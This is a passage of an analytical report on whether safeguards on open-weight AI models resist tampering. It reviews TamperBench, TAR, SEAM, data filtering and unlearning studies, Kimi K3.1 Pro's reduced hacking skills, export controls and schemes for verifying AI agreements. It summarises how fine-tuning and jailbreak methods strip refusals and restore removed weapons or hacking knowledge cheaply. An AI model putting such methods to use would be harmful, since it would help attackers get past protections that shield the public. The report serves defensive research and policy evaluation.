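TAR did slightly better than the other defences, lowering the worst harm score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. But the defended model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended version. Of the 27 points lost, eight came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. TAR therefore lowered the model's score by 60 percent, while TamperBench allowed an attacker to lower it by no more than 10 percent.

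The team also applied seven published defences to three models, using the settings the defences' designers recommended. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better when the team tuned them and limited the attacker to 64 steps and very little harmful data. Under those conditions, Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version the team tried.

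Several of these defences were designed to resist weaker attackers, which makes their original claims more defensible. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can limit how much they train it and what data they use, but it cannot limit someone who has downloaded the weights in these ways.

TamperBench's harm score measures how willing and convincing a model is, but a convincing answer about a weapon may still be wrong. Casper and a second TamperBench researcher worked on the review, so TamperBench and the review are not fully independent. But Hossain and colleagues published their tools, so anyone who thinks a defence deserved a better result can rerun the tests.

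### Defences against the wrong attack

In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against two well-known methods that don't involve fine-tuning. The table shows how many harmful requests an 8-billion-weight Llama model answered before and after they used the more effective method.

| Harm test | Ordinary refusal training | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
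| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the tests. TAR held up better, though the size of its advantage is uncertain because the paper gives its final HarmBench rate as 33 percent in one place and 77 percent in another. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 96 variations worked, which raises the rates, but far fewer variations produced most of the effect. They also trained their own versions of both defences, and the designers might have produced stronger ones.

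TAR and SEAM were meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model into harmful behaviour. Kuo and colleagues point out that the model had already learned much harmful information in its original training, so an attacker only had to get past the refusals. The designers had not tested for this. Kuo and colleagues propose an addition to both defences that lowers attack success rates by 10 to 20 percent, but many remain high.

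### Leaving the dangerous material out

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

Their filter has two stages. A simple program first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. About 92 percent of documents pass without further checks. A small AI model then selects which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list flagged, about 8 percent of documents, many of them harmless.

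O'Brien and colleagues also improved the test. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and created a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

On this second version, the filtered models scored at about chance, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text. That was more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid those defences but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

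The designers ran these tests themselves, but they fine-tuned for longer than any comparable study they could find. They were also frank about the limits:

- A filtered model can still use information that someone supplies. When the team gave it a passage containing the answer, it did well on the biology questions. Adding another defence prevented this, but no combination survived both fine-tuning and supplied information.
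- Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests.
- The models were small, covered one subject and were less capable than others of their size.

The first limit matters more now that many AI systems can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the information by searching could also read it without the model. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less so if the model can explain a difficult paper or combine information from several.

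Casper and colleagues' review describes mixed results elsewhere. The effects of filtering seem to last when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a narrow topic. One attempt at filtering in gpt-oss did not work. Developers often do not say how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Someone able to run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost at $50 per fine-tuning run. The original team had needed about 17 hours on two processors for four runs, or about 8.5 processor-hours each, which the paper rounds up to 10 hours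 at $5 an hour.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, also tested filtering on protein language models. These models learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The team trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made predictions about viral proteins worse but barely changed predictions about other proteins, and the effect was larger in bigger models.

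Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost between $47 and $79 and used at most about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of the 315 billion in the original training. Filtering therefore removed the ability selectively, as claimed, but the claim that the removal lasts did not hold up, at least against someone who has the data.

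Other researchers measure tamper resistance by how much text, counted in tokens, it takes to undo a safeguard. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text from training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The advantage of filtering over RMU, the unlearning method that outsiders had already defeated, depended heavily on how the filtering was done. In the largest models, undoing the filtering of whole documents took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, while undoing the removal of individual medical words and phrases took 13 times as much.

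In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by using some of the removed medical text during training to push the model away from the subject. They measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Study | Model size | Safeguard | Training that restored the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights | Filtering alone | 0.10 million tokens |
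| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights | Filtering viral proteins | Up to 1.3 billion tokens |

Undoing the safeguard took 20 times as much training with suppression as with filtering alone, up from about 3 times in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is still very little, enough for about 64 training steps at the batch size that O'Brien and colleagues used.

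These figures are hard to compare because each study defines recovery differently. A model probably needs much less text to learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers than to learn to answer difficult questions about them. That may be why filtering looks so much weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's study than in O'Brien and colleagues'. A claim such as "20 times more resistant" means little without the starting figure and the ability that the attacker is trying to restore.

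### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks while trying to preserve general programming skills.

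Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

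The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model is still a much better hacking tool than the one it replaced. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The released model kept 47.7 of those points, or about five-sixths.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its own results are consistent with that aim, since they place the released model behind both DeepSeek's model and the best closed models. They do not show that the model is safe from misuse, and Moonshot did not claim that it is.

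The comparison also does not measure tamper resistance, because it tests the model as released, not after someone has fine-tuned it on the missing material. There is reason to expect the model to be less resistant than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training on top, so the company did not start again from filtered text. K3 already had considerable hacking ability. NIST reports that in tests by American and British government evaluators, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

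Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the cuts frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that the announcement is not a technical report. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question for filtering because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. In a related argument for open models, Moonshot says they help more organisations find flaws in their own software.

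### Is a higher cost worth having?

Defenders of these methods can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that the methods are useful. Many people who might misuse a model lack skill, money or patience, and some would give up if misuse took more than a simple download. O'Brien and colleagues add that the main obstacle may be finding good training material. They note that WMDP's data and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate is rough. Some of the $200,000 paid for exam questions that an attacker would not need, but truly dangerous data could be harder to obtain than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute.

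The argument is strongest for subjects where data is scarce. There, a safeguard that costs $50 of computing to undo might still delay an attacker for months. The argument is weaker for hacking, where much of the material is public.

The reply also has to account for sharing, because an attacker who restores a dangerous ability can publish the modified model for others to use without paying to restore it again. If restoring an ability takes $50 of computing and $50,000 of data and expert help, and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is about $50 per user. An eavesdropper facing 40-bit encryption, by contrast, had to pay for each new key, though only about eight cents. A safeguard on an open-weight model therefore has to deter the most capable person willing to share, as well as the typical user.

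A meaningful measure of tamper resistance would give the total cost, including data and expert time, of restoring a specific ability to a specific level. Outsiders free to choose their own methods would run the test and report its date and how much other ability the model lost. The 1994 estimate for the Clipper chip, one to four years for a laboratory spending millions of dollars, had roughly this form. Most studies of AI safeguards report only training steps or tokens, and the dollar figures from Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of data.

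Some developers assume that safeguards will fail instead of relying on tamper resistance. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* explains. These versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level for biology. The American company Thinking Machines Lab did a similar study before releasing its Inkling models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls removing dangerous abilities through data selection "an active research question rather than an established solution".

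This kind of test checks whether a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, which is a better basis for an irreversible decision than a count of steps. But the result depends on how hard the developer tries, and people may later find ways to get more capability out of the same weights. Both companies also compared their models with what was already available. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. That standard becomes easier to meet each time someone releases a more dangerous open-weight model.

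## AI rules and proposals that depend on such claims

No major AI rule or proposed agreement yet appears to let a developer publish a dangerous model because the model has unlearned something or resists tampering. The closest is a European Union requirement that covers safeguards of every kind.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that make the most advanced models. In July 2025 officials published a voluntary code that offers them one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the code, covers safeguards. Its lead drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories promise that their safeguards will be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning, and that they will take their release plans into account. A company that wants to publish weights therefore has to argue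 either that its safeguards survive fine-tuning or that the model is acceptable without them. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse, and keeping the weights private at first. They do not include unlearning, though companies may use other emerging methods.

The drafters did not define "sufficiently". They were more exact about weight theft, describing an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They set no budget for fine-tuning and required only that testers match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model.

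The code addresses some weaknesses of earlier regimes. The more a company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it. The company must also consider whether the safeguard will become less effective later. In its report to regulators, it must name foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold, much like the expiry condition in a safety case. Independent evaluators normally test the model too, but a company may proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the company can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but not copies people have already downloaded.

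A company need not guard a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense only if a thief could use the downloadable model just as well, whatever safeguards it came with, which suggests that the drafters did not expect safeguards on open models to last. Each release of a stronger open model also exempts more closed models from the security rules.

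The code relies more explicitly on tamper-resistant hardware. Signatories protect unpublished weights by keeping encryption keys in a security chip and, where appropriate, running models in processors that provide attestation. This is close to the use chip makers intend, because the company using the hardware wants the protection to work.

The AI Act also presumes that a model is in the top category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The lead drafters warned that this threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, most of them well behind the leading ones. They suggested reviewing the code about every two years. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, regulators can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

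### Scientific reports and company frameworks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) notes, so it bases no rule on either claim. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the report describes training for tamper resistance as promising but so far hard to achieve robustly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats reliable unlearning as still to be developed and calls the safeguards on released models relatively easy to remove.

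Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes model weights. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even from versions that other people have maliciously fine-tuned.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages or to approved users.
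- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

A green rating therefore does not require tamper resistance. In the yellow zone, the remaining risk depends largely on whether safeguards would survive further training. Tse and colleagues judge that people can often remove refusals and reverse unlearning in a few steps. They consider data filtering one of the most durable defences, though not a complete one. They conclude that a capability tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one.

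The framework sets no numerical limits for this and recommends an overall judgement that includes how well society could withstand misuse. Two careful developers could reach opposite answers about the same model, and an outsider would have no test to repeat. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in open release. Still, the framework's advice to assume that attackers will modify the model is sound, and it matches what OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab did before publishing weights.

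In August, Z.AI announced a staged release of GLM-5.3, citing dual-use risks. The company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives a developer time to find and fix faults before taking the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

Chinese and American officials have relied on other measures. According to Tse and colleagues, the AI safety framework of TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, calls for shared rules on open models, warnings to users and a list of prohibited uses. These measures place duties on people and do not depend on any claim about what a model's weights can withstand.

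In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models only, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The bureau later said it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The American limits now in force apply to chips.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

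On 7 October 2022, the bureau restricted sales to China of chips that reached both of two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. The second limit mattered because chips in a large training run have to share results constantly.

The measure of computing speed multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. Its links carried 600 gigabytes a second, exactly at the other limit. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but whose links carried 400 gigabytes a second. It later offered a similar version of its next chip, called the H800.

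These chips were legal to sell and still very useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had to work around the slower links, so the limit probably hindered them somewhat, but it did not keep Chinese developers from training advanced models.

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the test of link speed, so a high computing score was enough to restrict a chip, and added a test of computing power relative to the chip's area. Officials presented the package as closing loopholes, and the press expected at least yearly updates, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below another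 of the revised limits, 2,400.

Reactor designers who choose uranium enriched to 19.75 percent do much the same thing. A company that loses sales by exceeding a threshold has good reason to build the best product it can just below it, and doing so breaks no rule.

The government has since loosened one part of the controls and tightened another. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to China for chips scoring below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit, if their memory was also below a set speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Officials now judge each application separately, under several conditions:

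- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Shipments to China and Macau total no more than half of those to American customers.
- The buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment.

The first condition excludes any new chip designed to fit under the limit, whether or not officials intended that. The second caps quantity, as the 20 percent rule for uranium once did before losing its cap within a few years. The laboratory tests are also useful, but they can confirm only that a chip is as slow as its maker says, not that a chip of that speed is safe to sell. The bureau does not argue that it is safe, and defends the policy mainly as a way to keep the United States ahead.

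Limiting a chip's speed cannot control who uses it over the internet. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop companies based in arms-embargoed countries, including China, from training advanced models on American chips in other countries' data centres. Chip exporters and data centres must check who owns and controls their customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion, and gives companies with sales under way 90 days to obtain them. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), so there is no record yet of how well it works.

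### Checking an agreement on AI development

Export controls restrict rivals without their consent, but an agreement would require each side to accept checks on its own data centres. Two studies describe in detail how inspectors might carry out those checks.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to find AI chips, confirm that known chips are not training a very large model, and confirm that test results belong to the right model. The following year, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of checks. Three use hardware inside the chips or attached to them, and the others use whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The table combines the main methods from both studies.

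| Method | What has to be true | What could still work if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that sign records of their own work | Nobody can extract the signing key or hide a flaw in the design | Devices attached outside the chip |
| Taps on the links between chips | Analysts can tell declared work from hidden work in the traffic | Sensors, and repeating samples of the declared work |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Power use gives a good estimate of total computing, and cheats cannot fake the repeated samples | Taps on the links |
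| Chips that report their location | Nobody can extract the key and fake the location | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras |
| Slow links between small groups of chips | Large training runs need fast links | Records of each chip's work, partly repeated by inspectors |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Enough people know about the cheating, and some reveal it | All the hardware methods |

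Scher and Thiergart would use inspectors' access to data centres to make up for technology that fails or does not exist yet. They concede that most of the methods need years of research, but think countries could verify many agreements soon if they let inspectors in. This is plausible for counting chips but harder to believe for judging what the chips are doing. Repeating a sample of the work to check it requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

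The 2022 export rule, like the slow-link method, depended on link speed. Scher and Thiergart propose a much stronger version, which would apply the limit to groups of chips, perhaps 128 at a time, and have inspectors watch the cables. But researchers keep finding ways to train models across distant sites with less communication, and each improvement weakens the assumption behind the limit.

Baker and colleagues argue that each of the six layers, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are "largely independent". If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation and the layers were independent, all six would miss it one time in 64. If one weakness defeated all three hardware layers, the other three would miss it one time in eight. Some common weakness is likely, because the taps and the sensors both need physically secured computers to analyse their data, and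 the host country would control the building around them. The M85 bomblet's main fuze and its backup also shared a weakness.

The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, and no laboratory can defeat them with a $50 device. But nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes informants. Baker and colleagues, who drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack.

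Neither scheme depends on unlearning or on tamper-resistant models. An agreement could still depend on those claims, for instance if it allowed countries to release any model that scores below a set level on a weapons test. Inspectors might then prove beyond doubt that the declared model got the declared score, without learning whether its weapons knowledge had been removed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave open which technical rules would make people safer.

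Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe the same gap from an arms control perspective in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful ability before it causes damage, and methods for examining a model's internals do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

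Baker and colleagues designed their checks for thousands of chips running for months, and deliberately left smaller users alone. But researchers have restored filtered knowledge to a small open model with about $50 of computing. Inspectors could therefore verify every large training run and still miss someone removing the safeguards from a published model.

### The argument over open release

Some people would allow open release once a developer has shown that its safeguards will last. Tse and colleagues lean this way for models in the yellow zone, and *Beyond the Binary* likewise rejects a simple choice between open and closed. This approach would keep many of the benefits of openness and reward developers for better safeguards. But nobody has agreed on a pass mark, or on how to allow for attacks invented after release.

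Other proposals would control chips or model weights. Chips are physical objects, a few companies make the best ones, and inspectors can count them. Hatz describes one such plan, "Chips for Peace", in which countries would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits and jointly withhold key inputs from countries that refused to take part. These controls apply before a dangerous model exists or leaves its developer, so they do not depend on its safeguards withstanding attack. But they do little once a model's weights are published, and more efficient training methods let people do more with fewer chips.

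They may also be unfair. Hatz cites work arguing that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and countries outside a chip-owning club might feel the same. Blanket bans also hurt harmless users. Baker and colleagues suggest that good verification could replace some bans, because sellers could check what customers did with the chips.

A third group thinks that restricting open models does more harm than good. Open weights allow outside scrutiny, let hospitals keep sensitive data on their own computers, and help people adapt models to neglected languages. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. Supporters of open release also argue that a ban protects nobody if the new model offers little beyond existing tools.

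That argument is strong for a model much less capable than the leading ones, but weaker for the first open model with a particular dangerous ability. Several releases that each add a little risk can also create a large risk together.

Much of the dispute is about how much time a restriction would gain. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Opponents can argue that a delay of a few months does not justify a restriction. Supporters can answer that a few months is enough time to fix many software flaws, though probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

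## How often the claims failed, and why

The cases so far contain 22 claims specific enough to score. Where officials made several claims about one system, as they did about the Clipper chip, each claim has its own row.

| Claim | Made | What a rule or proposal took from it | Verdict | Error | Years until exposed | Exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denatured plutonium cannot make an effective bomb | 1946 | Light control of power stations, in a plan nobody adopted | Probably false when made | False reassurance | 16 (31 in public) | US weapons programme |
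| Uranium ore is rare enough to control | 1946 | International ownership of mines, in the same plan | False when made | False reassurance | About 10 | Later finds of ore |
| Uranium is safe up to 10% enrichment, or up to 20% in small amounts | 1954 | Limits on exported reactor fuel | Held so far | None | – | – |
| Uranium below 20% is safe in any amount | By 1979 | Lighter security | True only for small amounts | False reassurance | 5 to 45 | Weapon physicists |
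| About 170 posts could identify 90% of 5-kiloton tests | 1958 | Draft test ban | Held so far | None | – | – |
| Hundreds of earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton tests | 1959 | Demands for inspections | False when made | False alarm | About 10 | Government-funded seismologists |
| A cavity could hide all but the largest tests | 1959 | Doubts about a full ban | True only for small tests | False alarm | 7 to 29 | US government tests and a study for Congress |
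| Seismic data show a likely Soviet breach of the 150-kiloton limit | 1981 | A case against ratifying the treaty | False when made | False alarm | 7 to 9 | Seismologists and a joint experiment |
| An intact seal means untouched contents | 1960s | Fewer measurements of nuclear material | Probably false when made | False reassurance | About 30 | Los Alamos testers |
| *E. coli* K-12 with foreign DNA could cause epidemics | 1974 | A pause, then strict rules | False when made | False alarm | About 3 | Infection specialists |
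| Weakened K-12 dies outside the laboratory | 1976 | Permission for riskier experiments | Held so far | None | – | – |
| Only governments can break 40-bit keys | 1992 | Export limit | Probably false when made | False reassurance | 3 | A researcher and a student |
| 56-bit keys are good enough for ten years | 1996 | A higher export limit, adopted after the claim had failed | Probably false when made | False reassurance | 2 | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
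| Weak export ciphers will stay abroad | Mid-1990s | Separate export versions | False when made | False reassurance | About 20 | Academic researchers |
| The GEA-1 and TEA1 ciphers are as strong as their keys look | 1990s | Nothing; export rules led to the hidden weakness | False when made | False reassurance | Over 20 | Outside researchers |
| Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, is strong | 1993 | Federal standard | Held so far | None | – | – |
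| Nobody can extract the Clipper chip's secrets | 1993 | One shared key in every chip | Untested in public | Unknown | – | – |
| Nobody can use Clipper without escrow | 1993 | Promise of police access | False when made | False reassurance | 1 | An invited outsider |
| Self-destructing bomblets fail less than 1% of the time | By 2003 | Proposed treaty exemption | Roughly true, but only on hard test ranges | False reassurance | 4 | Field researchers |
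| Unlearned models score near chance on direct questions | 2024 | Nothing yet | Held so far | None | – | – |
| Unlearned models lack the knowledge even when jailbroken | 2024 | Nothing yet | Probably false when made | False reassurance | 0.5 | Outside researchers |
| Safeguards survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning | 2024 | Nothing yet | True only in the designers' own tests | False reassurance | Under 1 | Outside testers |

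The table leaves out the FBI's warning that encryption would shelter criminals, because nobody can score a forecast that has no date.

### The count

Sixteen of the 22 claims failed: 12 were false reassurances and four were false alarms. Five have held so far, and one is untested. Excluding the three claims about AI models, 14 of 19 failed.

Five of the claims judged to have failed could reasonably be counted as having held. The nuclear industry has never accepted that the 1962 test settled the question of power-station plutonium, and the American Nuclear Society defends the 20 percent line. Albert Latter was right that a cavity muffles an explosion. The committee that backed 56-bit keys had acknowledged that highly motivated organisations might break them. Some designers of tamper-resistant models promised protection only against weaker attackers. If all five claims are counted as having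 held, the number of failures falls to 11, half the total.

A sceptic could also count more of the claims as failures. Nobody built the 1958 detection network, although Richards and Zavales estimate that it would have performed about ten times better than the United States was asking for in 1963. The government retired Skipjack after about half the time its reviewers had expected it to last. If both claims count as failures, and if a determined laboratory could have opened the Clipper chip, the number of failures rises to 19.

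The result also depends on how finely we divide the cases. If we count only the claim that mattered most to the rule in each of the seven historical cases, six claims failed and only the one about weakened bacteria held.

### Why 16 out of 22 is not a failure rate

These claims come from cases that left a detailed public record, usually because something went wrong or people fought over them, so they are not a random sample. Many rules depend on the fact that ordinary power-station fuel cannot explode like a bomb, but few people study that claim because it has caused no trouble. Testers such as the Los Alamos team also expect to defeat whatever they test.

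Secrecy also distorts the count, and nobody outside government can tell in which direction. Officials hid the 1962 plutonium test for 15 years, and intelligence agencies may know of other failures, or of safeguards that survived serious attacks. Krass (1985), in a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, called verification the arms control subject "most shrouded in secrecy, technical mystification and rhetorical distortion".

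There seems to be no systematic study of how often technical claims in arms control or dual-use regulation turn out to be right. Baker and colleagues survey the research on verification, which covers how treaties were designed, negotiated, carried out and checked, but they mention no such tally. Smith's *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* describes a related attempt to mark the CIA's judgements right or wrong and calculate a score, but this proved impossible.

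The closest thing to a proper count comes from cryptography. In 2017 NIST published 69 complete entries in a contest to find encryption that quantum computers could not break. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) checked what had happened to all 69 by November 2023. He counted an entry as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than a standard cipher with a 128-bit key.

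| Group | Entries | Known to be broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complete entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after the first round of public review | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

This is much better evidence than the table of 22 claims, because Bernstein included every entry in a well-known contest instead of picking interesting ones. The shares are minimums, since Bernstein counted doubtful cases as unbroken and someone may still break the remaining designs. They cover new designs that experts had submitted for others to attack, so they do not give a failure rate for seals or bomblets.

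NIST's choices failed at a higher rate than the whole group of entries that were still unbroken when it chose. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would do this badly less than 1 percent of the time, and suggests that NIST may have put speed ahead of security. That overstates the evidence. Given the 12 later failures, a random choice of 28 entries would include at least ten of them about 4 percent of the time. Four of the ten also belonged to one family of designs that were broken together. Bernstein helped design some of the competing entries and has criticized how NIST ran the contest. But the high failure rates do not depend on this comparison, and anyone can check them against the published attacks.

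### What the failures had in common

None of the 16 failures happened solely because somebody later invented a better method. Twelve of the failed claims were false or probably false from the start, and the other four were true only under narrower conditions than people assumed.

Technical progress did more to end false alarms, as when seismologists learned to use surface waves to recognise explosions, though some of the evidence was available early. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the formula used for Nevada tests gave its yield as 300 kilotons. American officials therefore had a clear example of the error 16 years before 1981, when the government began repeatedly accusing the Soviet Union of likely violations. But the AI claims are too recent for a fair test of whether technical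 progress will make them fail, and faster computers will eventually make Skipjack's 80-bit keys easy to search.

Adversaries who adapt explain more of the failures. Eight of the 12 false reassurances concerned seals, ciphers, escrow or AI models, all of which somebody could study and attack. The M85 bomblet doesn't fit this explanation, because it failed without anyone trying to make it fail. Skipjack doesn't fit either, because leading cryptographers attacked it without finding a practical shortcut. The claim about the weakened bacteria faced no adversary and held up, which is consistent with the explanation, but the harmlessness of K-12 could equally be the reason.

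A lack of testing by anyone but the makers can explain only some of the failures. It fits the M85, the secret ciphers and the AI safeguards. But NIH certified the weakened bacteria largely on their builder's data, and that claim held. The forecast about 56-bit keys failed even though independent cryptographers had already published estimates that contradicted it.

Outside testing made a clearer difference to how quickly people discovered a failure. Outsiders exposed six false reassurances within four years, once they had the product, its remains or its specifications and a reason to attack the claim. The six were the two key lengths, Clipper's escrow, the M85 and the two AI claims. The errors about plutonium and the secret ciphers took much longer to reach the public. Access alone was not enough. Anyone could have examined commercial seals or the old ciphers in web browsers, but for decades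 hardly anyone did so closely. The AI claims also make the pattern look stronger than it is, because a claim made in 2024 cannot yet have stood for 20 years.

Differences between test conditions and real use explain errors in both directions. The M85 did well on gravel and unlearned models did well on multiple-choice questions, but both did worse in other conditions. In the other direction, the accusations of Soviet cheating came from applying measurements from Nevada to different rock in Kazakhstan, as Evernden and Marsh argued at the time. Test conditions do not explain why short keys failed, since searching them takes the same number of guesses in a laboratory as anywhere else.

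Experts' caveats often got lost when other people used their work. The clearest case is the 20 percent line, which lost its limit on quantity. In 1946 Time reported that the State Department's plan depended on denaturing to be effective, although the scientists said denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety.

Officials also misused caveats by treating uncertainty as evidence of cheating. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300, because yield estimates were uncertain by a factor of two. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at more than 600. A government planning to cheat therefore could not count on its tests being underestimated.

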